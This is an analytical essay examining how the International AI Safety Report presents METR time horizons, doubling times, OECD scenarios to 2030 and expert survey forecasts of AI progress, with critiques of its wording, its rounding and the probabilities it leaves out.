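The 2025 Report came out two months before METR introduced the method. Its evidence on autonomous work came from an earlier METR experiment by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues, published in November 2024, which compared AI agents with human experts on seven problems in machine learning research. The problems included speeding up code for AI chips and finding the best way to use a training budget. Wijk's team collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. The agents could divide their time between several attempts and keep the best result. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total they scored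 twice as high as the agents.

Wijk's team gave humans and agents the same amount of time and compared their progress, so the hours in that experiment are not time horizons. In a time horizon, human time measures a task's difficulty, and a run counts as a success only if it reaches a set standard. All seven problems later went into the time-horizon task set, each with a length of eight hours. The best 50% horizon around the time of the 2025 Report was much shorter than two hours, though a reader of the Report could easily conclude that agents could already handle two-hour jobs.

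Bengio gives that shorter figure in the First Key Update, reporting that the leading 50% time horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The update also explains the success rate and says that task length refers to human working time.

The 2026 Report switches to a different scale. Its list of key developments states that agents can now "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The Report gives no success rate in that sentence, but the numbers fit the 80% horizon, not the 50% one. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and the previous record was 20. METR's November 2025 estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, was 173 minutes at 50%. Dividing this by 5.5, the ratio of GPT-5's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, gives an estimated 80% horizon of about 31 minutes. The leading 50% horizon was already several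 hours.

"Reliably" is a strong word for a success rate of 80%. An agent that fails one task in five will complete five independent tasks in a row only about a third of the time. But the sentence also understates what agents could do if taken literally, because GPT-5 already succeeded every time on some tasks of 90 minutes or more. It would have been clearer to say that the best agents succeed at about 80% of software tasks that take a human half an hour.

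### Growth rates implied by the two pairs of figures

Each pair of figures implies a doubling time. Going from 18 minutes to two hours is a 6.7-fold increase, or 2.7 doublings, in twelve months, so the doubling time is 4.4 months. This is an upper limit because the later figure is "over" two hours. Going from ten minutes to 30 is only 1.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 7.6 months. This is also an upper limit, because the earlier figure is "under" ten minutes. If that figure was six minutes, the doubling time would be 5.2 months.

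The two pairs are therefore compatible, and Kwa's finding that both horizons grow at about the same rate suggests that the true values are similar. But rounding alone would probably lead a policymaker with only the published figures to calculate, wrongly, that progress had slowed from a doubling every four months to one every seven or eight.

Small differences in the doubling time have a large effect by 2030. The table starts with an 80% horizon of half an hour and projects it 48 months ahead, to early 2030.

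| Assumed doubling time | Basis | 80% horizon after 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's long-run trend, rounded | 58 hours |
| 196 days | The same trend without rounding | about 87 hours |
| 131 days | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | about 1,150 hours |
| 4 months | The recent trend, rounded | about 2,050 hours |
| 89 days | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | about 45,000 hours |

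A 58-hour task is about a week and a half of work, 2,050 hours is a full working year, and 45,000 hours is more than 20 working years. The statistical interval for the 131-day estimate (107 to 161 days) alone gives a range of about 270 to 6,400 hours. Starting from the 50% horizon would make every figure in the table about five times larger.

In the 2026 Report's middle path to 2030, progress continues "at current rates". For time horizons, that could mean doubling every seven months or every four, and the resulting horizons differ by a factor of 35. A country preparing for agents that can do a week's programming unsupervised would probably make different plans from one preparing for agents that can do a year's. The doubling time and the years it covers need to appear next to any such projection.

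Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 50% horizon more cautiously. They expected it to reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and warned that the trend might change or might not apply to real work. They also pointed out that a uniform error in the horizons would shift the forecast date less than one might expect. If every horizon were ten times too long, the date would be just under two years later, assuming a doubling time of seven months.

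### Software tasks and real work

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so, as METR itself says, a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI system can do any two-hour job. In follow-up work, its researchers found similar exponential trends in other domains, so the growth rate may carry over to other kinds of work. The horizons themselves differed greatly between domains, and the researchers expect them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

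The First Key Update says that similar trends may apply in other areas, such as visual computer use (operating software by looking at the screen) and self-driving. But it cautions that AI systems perform worse in these areas and that the evidence is less robust.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and they don't require negotiating with a colleague or guessing what a client wants. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This is some evidence that the trend also applies to messier work, though even the messiest tasks in the set were probably tidier than ordinary office work. METR later found that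 agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

METR's contractors had also never seen the code before. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that METR counts as two hours might take an experienced employee between 7 and 24 minutes. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

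People often leave out these limits when they share the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts that imply AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. For the reasons above, METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

The largest estimate of the gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. According to a news article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Naam estimates that the horizon for real tasks at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, which would be roughly nine hours and six hours.

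The data are valuable because they come from real work, but the comparison is less direct than the title of Naam's essay suggests. He did not compare the companies' figures with horizons that METR had measured for those models. He estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. Familiarity might explain another part. If the companies measured task length by how long their own staff would need, METR's factor of 5 to 18 would account for much of a 33-fold difference. Some of the tasks that employees give to AI may also be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. Even so, a large gap probably remains. OpenAI itself reports that its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, and Epoch AI came to a similar conclusion when it gave six models tasks from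 its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Levels, growth rates and modelling choices

A time horizon is a statistical estimate, and it has become more sensitive to the details of the analysis as AI systems have improved. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones. In a research note that month, METR (2026) explained that this sensitivity has grown because the best models succeed at most of the tasks. They fail so few that the position of the curve depends heavily on a handful of long tasks.

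The human times are uncertain too. People failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks in the original study (272 of 558), but only successful attempts count towards a task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

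Kwa's team had expected this. If the task set happens to contain unusually easy tasks of a certain length, the estimates for all the models rise together and the slope barely changes. The Report can therefore treat METR's growth rates as more reliable than any single horizon, provided it states the period they cover. Moving the start of the trend from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by more than half, a much bigger change than any in the re-analysis. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler says could affect the slope but that he could not test.

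METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by re-analysing the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes, although it rises almost steadily outside that range. Their version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach.

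The 2026 Report's two figures, under ten minutes and about half an hour, are probably both inside the flat range. A system needs only a little more ability to get from one to the other, so the tripling exaggerates the progress. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so an extrapolation from half an hour starts just where each doubling should begin to require more ability. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, and horizons well above half an hour have kept growing quickly since.

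A forum essay from August 2026, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, takes the objection further. It argues that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of capability, the way one degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat. If so, "exponential progress" describes METR's chart but not necessarily AI capability. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the shape of the curve. But a government often wants to know how long a task it can give an AI system, and a horizon provides a rough answer whether or not its units are even.

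The Report included only some of these caveats. The First Key Update mentions the weaker evidence from other domains and says that agents work "largely in controlled environments". Its paragraph on time horizons does not mention the lack of long tasks or give an interval. METR's interval for GPT-5 at the time ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so the true figure behind "over two hours" could have been little more than one hour or nearly five. In the 2026 Report's list of key developments, the main caveats are the word "some", the reference to programmers and a remark that performance is still "jagged". The list does not mention that the half-hour figure has a margin of error.

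### The newest horizons and the limits of the test

Within weeks of the 2026 Report, METR (2026) wrote in its progress report for February that the leading systems had nearly saturated even its enlarged task set. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, gives an example in her March post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. She does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

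In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test could still show that a model had passed 16 hours, but not by how much.

Other evidence suggested that AI could complete much longer tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. A typical example is rewriting an existing program in another language. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

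METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies public models, with an emphasis on skills that could speed up AI research, and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. He also notes that most of the human completion times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

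These results fit the faster trend better. METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. A year later, the horizon would be about 17.5 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 43 hours, close to a working week, if it doubled every four. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month around mid-2027, about a year before the earliest date in Kwa's range.

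The same update shows much weaker results for AI on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2026 Report, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend yet.

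METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every seven months, but both news accounts say it showed four. Four months is closer to the rate since 2023 in Time Horizon 1.1. A writer who takes the number from the press and the date from the original paper will combine two different trends.

### Has progress accelerated?

Whether the Report should use a doubling time of seven months or four depends largely on whether progress really sped up or the recent models METR tested just happened to do well. There were early hints of a speed-up. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, compared with 210 days historically. But these estimates relied on few models.

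Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most systematic test. The researchers used four measures of capability: METR's 50% horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for mathematics, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. They fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to curves that shoot up towards infinity. They repeatedly hid the later data, fitted the curves to the earlier data, and checked how well each one predicted the following six months. Testing the curves on hidden data is a sensible precaution because a curve that bends upwards will often fit past data better.

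Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines fit the data best overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived in 2024, then improved two to three times as fast as before. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. It also cannot separate the effect of step-by-step reasoning from that of the growth in reinforcement learning and inference scaling, because they all arrived within a few months of each other.

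Progress on WeirdML V2 was steady throughout, while progress on the other three measures accelerated. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so it might have missed a change. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's results on judgement fit the same pattern, which is a good reason not to apply the four-month doubling to work in general.

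For software tasks, the evidence now supports a doubling time of around four months in recent years, but this pace may not last until 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the seven-month trend. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of developers' compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the rest. METR's latest estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, is also about tenfold a year, so it shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

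## Presenting disagreement and uncertainty

Trend data cannot show whether the recent pace will last, so the Report's writers also have to describe what experts expect, and the experts disagree. Writers can present the disagreement in roughly four ways: describe the rival camps, give a range wide enough to include everyone's view, attach probabilities to particular outcomes, or write scenarios without ranking them.

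The Interim Report and the 2025 Report mainly give a range and briefly describe the competing views. The 2026 Report relies on scenarios and adds a few probabilities. This gives readers more information, but it still leaves out most of what its sources contain about how likely experts think each outcome is.

### "Slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly"

In the summary of the Interim Report, Bengio writes that different experts support the possibility of AI capabilities advancing "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". The 2025 Report lists the same three possibilities. Bengio also explains that there was no consensus on how to predict progress, so there was no accepted way to choose between these views.

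The formula protects readers from false confidence, because a minister who has heard only from an AI company or only from a sceptic learns that serious researchers disagree. But the three speeds are undefined. If AI systems can do a day's programming unaided in 2030, one reader could call that slow progress and another rapid. Almost nothing could prove the range wrong, and a government can't use it to choose between policies that suit different speeds.

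A longer version in the Interim Report is also unclear about how much experts disagree. It says that some think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely", but one person could hold both views. Someone who gives a slowdown an 85% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance thinks that the first is by far the most likely and that the second is possible. That person disagrees with experts who think extremely rapid progress is likely, but the sentence groups those experts with others who think it is only possible. It also doesn't indicate how many experts hold each view, since "some" could mean a handful or most of the field.

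Experts disagree with one another, and each is also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, measured both. Differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. About half of the variation would therefore remain even if all the experts came to share the same central estimate.

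The 2026 Report replaces the formula with its three paths to 2030 and names possible causes of a change of pace, such as shortages of data or energy. This is more useful because a government can watch for those causes. It adds that there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely.

### Can scaling lead to human-level AI?

Much of the disagreement about speed is over whether more resources and refinements of existing techniques are enough for rapid progress, or whether new research breakthroughs are needed. Bengio poses this question in the Interim Report.

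The case for scaling is based on past progress. Five years before the Interim Report, the leading language models could rarely write a coherent paragraph. By 2024 some could discuss a wide range of topics and write short programs, and developers mostly achieved this by using more resources and refining known methods. Some abilities that seemed missing needed only a small change. For example, models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. On this view, researchers don't have to know in advance what a system lacks, because further training will probably supply it.

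The opposing camp argues that deep learning, the method behind all these systems, lacks abilities that more data won't provide. These include reasoning about cause and effect, forming abstract ideas from a few examples, and using a model of the world to make flexible predictions. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the OECD's scenario paper (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), describes a strong version of this argument, in which current systems may work mainly by sophisticated memorisation and by filling in the gaps between examples, while their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. If so, progress could reach a ceiling, and past gains would not show how close it is.

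This would explain some odd failures. Bengio and colleagues note that models can do significantly worse on a mathematics problem when someone inserts irrelevant information. In one experiment the OECD paper cites, GPT-4 did well on standard tests of understanding other people's beliefs, but fell below chance after slight changes to the task. Defenders of scaling can reply that newer models often overcome such failures, which suggests that the models are immature rather than fundamentally limited.

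Results in mathematics have since provided some evidence against the memorisation view. Hobbs and colleagues report that in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest sets new problems each year, so memorised answers alone would not have been enough. The wider dispute remains open, because mathematics is unusually easy to check and METR still finds much weaker results on work that needs judgement.

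Reasoning models, which arrived a few months after the Interim Report, also make it hard to say which camp was right. Developers made them by applying an old technique, reinforcement learning, to language models on a large scale. Supporters of scaling can call this a refinement, while sceptics can call it the kind of breakthrough they thought progress required. The dispute would be easier to settle if sceptics named a task that they think AI cannot do without a new idea, and supporters gave a date by which they expect AI to do it.

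People can also agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about human-level AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But Epoch points out that someone could expect human-level AI much later because they think benchmarks reveal little about it. Epoch considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. More benchmark data would not resolve their disagreement. The 2026 Report cites Erdil's essay on this, but only on whether slow experiments could limit an acceleration.

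### Complaints about tone and hedging

Members of the Expert Advisory Panel can put objections on record, and Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, did so in a dissent at the end of the Interim Report. He acknowledged the effort to make the text balanced, but thought the language could suggest that humanity's outlook is bleak whatever anyone does. He worried that this would weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

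Seoighe objected to the tone, not to any growth rate. The summary partly addresses this, since Bengio writes there that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and that very positive outcomes are possible as well as very negative ones. However, the Interim Report focuses on risks and does not try to assess all of AI's benefits, so bad outcomes get more space. A reader who skips the statement of scope could easily take this to mean that bad outcomes are more likely.

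The opposite complaint is that the Report hedges too much. If every speed of progress has expert support, governments can find support for whatever they already want to do, whether that is waiting or acting. Bengio defends the approach in his foreword, saying that the writers aimed to treat disagreement with "intellectual honesty", and that analysing the differences helps policymakers and encourages research that could resolve them. He also concedes that a first attempt must have missed some perspectives and evidence.

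This is a good defence of describing the camps, because a reader can follow the arguments and look for evidence, but a weaker defence of the range, which doesn't break the disagreement down. The advisers included prominent sceptics and the Chair is known for his concern about advanced AI, so an undefined range may have been all that the contributors could agree on. The Interim Report says that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

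### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 Report introduced the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence. Waiting is most dangerous if capabilities improve in a sudden leap. Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to forecasting in their section on 2030. Policymakers can underestimate capabilities that emerge quickly, or overreact to technical advances that never lead to practical applications.

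Probabilities are useful here because the right choice often depends on them. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on preparations that would prevent a £10 billion loss if AI progress accelerated sharply, but would achieve nothing otherwise. The spending would be worthwhile on average if the chance of sharp acceleration were above 10%.

A forecast in the 2026 Report roughly fits this example. In a METR pilot study, participants estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Only the specialists' figure would justify the spending. If the possible loss were £100 billion, the threshold would fall to 1% and both figures would justify it, so the disagreement would not affect the decision.

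The same study found that the estimate rose to 18% if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues attribute this figure only to "forecasters", presumably meaning the superforecasters, since the specialists' estimate was already 20%. The text also doesn't give the number of participants, which matters for a pilot study.

Preparing measures in advance and linking them to warning signs can also ease the dilemma. The 2025 Report describes such arrangements, along with rules requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Warning signs help only if governments can respond in time. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold during a year-long legislative process.

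### The OECD's four scenarios

Bengio and colleagues conclude that planning for several scenarios is essential, and they use four scenarios from the OECD. The OECD team developed these by reviewing research, interviewing experts and extrapolating METR's time horizons, using information up to October 2025. The third column of the table comes from an annex to the OECD paper and does not appear in the 2026 Report.

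| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Assumed growth in task length | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take humans hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Doubles once, then stops | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for clearly defined tasks of hours or days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Discovery of antibiotics |
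| Progress continues | Do many professional digital tasks that take humans a month | Keeps doubling at the current rate | Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | DNA sequencing |

Hobbs and colleagues make the scenarios much easier to compare by using numerical assumptions. For software tasks, they start from GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. If the projection starts at GPT-5's release in August 2025, the horizon in mid-2030 would be about 4.6 hours if progress stalls, 60 hours if it slows and 700 hours if it continues.

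If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7 and so on. Infinitely many of them take only 70 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon in mid-2031. Nobody takes this literally, and Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". They estimate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speed-up per doubling, but could arrive in 2034 with a 3% speed-up and in 2037 with none.

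The OECD stops every projection at one month because it thinks time horizons aren't a useful measure beyond that. But it counts a month as 43,830 minutes, a calendar month including nights and weekends. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so the OECD's limit is more than four months of one person's work. The OECD also gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes in one passage, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.

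The scenarios are not fully independent of the Report. The OECD team interviewed nine experts, including Bengio and six Senior Advisers to the 2026 Report (Fredrik Heintz, Nick Jennings, Susan Leavy, Gopal Ramchurn, Stuart Russell and Alvaro Soto). An eighth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the AI Security Institute, where the Report's secretariat is based. The ninth, Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, has no obvious connection to the Report. The OECD paper also thanks members of the Report's writing team, including both lead writers, for their input.

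The 2026 Report discloses that the OECD collaborated on the scenarios, and a wider OECD expert group reviewed them. Still, when the Report cites the OECD for the view that all four scenarios are plausible, it is partly citing its own Chair and his advisers.

Hobbs and colleagues decided not to assign probabilities because the future is so uncertain. But they asked the nine experts what they expected, and the answers matched the "progress slows" and "progress continues" scenarios. The experts had low confidence in their predictions, and all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The 2026 Report includes the four scenarios but not the experts' answers. With those answers, policymakers would have known which two scenarios to treat as the central cases.

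The Report would have done better to mention it in a sentence, with the caveat that it comes from nine unsure people, mostly from the Report's own circle. Such weak evidence is a reasonable argument for leaving it out, but readers who see four scenarios side by side at similar length may well assume that they are about equally likely, which none of the sources claims.

For some purposes, scenarios don't need probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK's Government Office for Science in 2026, describes its scenarios as tools for stress-testing policy and as a shared baseline across government, not as predictions. A ministry could check whether its plan for retraining workers would make sense in each scenario. It would need probabilities if the plan worked in some scenarios and failed in others, or if money for the plan had to come from another one.

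The Government Office for Science notes that the future may also combine parts of several scenarios. The OECD paper has eight variants that allow for this, such as AI that advances quickly but cannot form lasting memories, or AI that remains almost useless for physical tasks. The 2026 Report leaves them out, which is a pity. METR's recent results show rapid gains on tasks that are easy to check and much weaker work on tasks that need judgement, which looks more like one of these uneven variants than any of the four main scenarios.

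### What the Forecasting Research Institute found

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel supplies probabilities from a much larger group. Its first paper, published in November 2025, covers three surveys of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The Institute also asked superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and rewards depend partly on how accurate the forecasts turn out to be.

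People with strong views may be more willing to join such a panel. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, while staff of the leading AI companies were underrepresented. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for this, and the results hardly changed. Arvind Narayanan, the sceptical Senior Adviser, co-wrote the paper, which makes a deliberate tilt towards rapid progress less likely.

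The table shows some of the results and what the 2026 Report's section on 2030 includes.

| Question | Median expert | Spread or comparison | In the 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 23% of experts expected at least 90%; the public's median was 50% | Yes, without the spread |
| Share of US electricity used for AI in 2030 | 7% | About 1% at the time of the survey | Yes, as 7.4% |
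| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles in 2030 | 20% | One superforecaster expected 17.3% | In words only |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | The public's median was 10% | No |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | A quarter of experts said below 30%, another quarter above 81% | No |

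Bengio and colleagues do not say how many experts took part or how much their forecasts differed. For FrontierMath, they write that experts forecast a 50% chance of reaching 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030. These figures are the median expert's central forecasts, but readers could mistake them for a shared view. A range covering the middle half of the experts would have shown how much they disagreed, in only a few more words.

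The 2026 Report also calls the FrontierMath problems "undergraduate-level", which makes the forecast seem less impressive than it is. Murphy and colleagues compare them to problems that might take a doctoral student several days. According to the Report's own technical supplement, about half need graduate-level knowledge and the hardest quarter are research-level.

The 2026 Report says that experts expect deployment of self-driving vehicles to be "limited" in 2030. The median expert in the survey expected a fifth of US ride-hailing trips to be autonomous that year, which some city governments would not consider limited. The Report could also have made a more informative comparison between forecasts if it had given this number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster predicts 2.2% for 2027, less than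 a third of the expert median of 7.3%, but his forecast for 2030 is close to the experts'.

Superforecasters generally expected slightly less progress than experts, and the public expected less still. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, although policymakers often assume that engineers and economists disagree about AI. The larger gap was between the panel and the heads of AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

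The survey also included a question that could have filled the gap in the OECD's scenarios. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists to estimate what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average expert's answers, 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, as the probabilities of those scenarios. These expected shares are not probabilities, because someone could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

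The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after a blogger called titotal explained the error, according to comments below its *Introducing LEAP*. Another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that participants had only three scenarios to choose from. Leaving this result out of the 2026 Report may have been wise. Read correctly, the result still suggests that experts expected about half of the panel to choose "moderate", which fits the OECD interviews reasonably well.

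### Forecasts and scenarios against events

Most of the panel's forecasts are about 2027 or later, but those about time horizons already look too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

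Respondents to the same survey also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If the best model now has a 50% horizon of about a working week (40 hours), and its 80% horizon is five to eight times shorter, as seems to have been typical earlier in 2026, then its 80% horizon is already between five and eight hours. This is a rough estimate, partly because METR has changed its tasks, but the experts' median forecast looks several years too late.

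The OECD's curves have been no more accurate for software. They put the 50% horizon in November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5, at about 10 hours if progress continued and 11 if it accelerated. On METR's revised task set, where GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer, these figures become roughly 16 and 17 hours, both less than half a working week. The ceiling in the "progress stalls" scenario was about seven hours on the revised tasks, and METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had passed it within weeks of the OECD paper's publication.

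This doesn't mean that the most extreme scenario, "Progress accelerates", is coming true. That scenario also requires AI to learn continuously on the job, manage social relationships and guide robots through complex environments, and software tasks are poor evidence for any of these abilities. Progress could also still stop. Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid advances until 2027 followed by a plateau. But a plateau at the level of late 2025 is no longer possible for software, so a policymaker who uses the 2026 Report's first scenario should raise its starting point.

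The panel's forecasts have moved slightly in the same direction as events. In 2025 and 2026, the Institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters, who had been the more cautious group, now also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) slightly earlier than the experts do. The Institute defines AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

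The Institute gives the expert median for AGI as 2050, but that date is conditional. Participants first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median estimate was 80%. The year 2050 is the median date if that happens. Together, the answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%, and about a 20% chance by 2039. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. A future edition that quotes the date without the condition would overstate the experts' confidence.

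## Dating the evidence and updating it

Every edition of the Report is slightly out of date when it appears, because the writers have to stop adding evidence some weeks before publication. The writing period for the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication. The 2026 Report uses evidence "published before December 2025", which was at least nine weeks old when the Report came out. Readers rely on each edition until the next one appears, so the evidence they see is often much older.

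| Publication | Latest evidence | Published | Age of evidence on publication | Age when the next publication on capabilities appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Report | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 8 weeks | 10 months |
| First Key Update | August 2025, for its main test scores | 15 October 2025 | 6 to 11 weeks | 5 to 6 months |
| 2026 Report | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 9 weeks | Over 12 months so far |

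A cut-off date also doesn't show how old the evidence is. For example, the 2026 Report's rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of models released up to 2023.

### The Chair's note on o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model 15 days after work on the text of the 2025 Report ended. Bengio added a "Chair's note" at the front and left the text unchanged. The note included a chart of test scores from June 2023 to December 2024. The tests included FrontierMath (which OpenAI had paid for), competition mathematics, software engineering and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Bengio wrote that o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests, and outperformed many human experts on some but not all of them. He also admitted that he was among the experts who had until recently thought the abstract reasoning result was out of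 reach.

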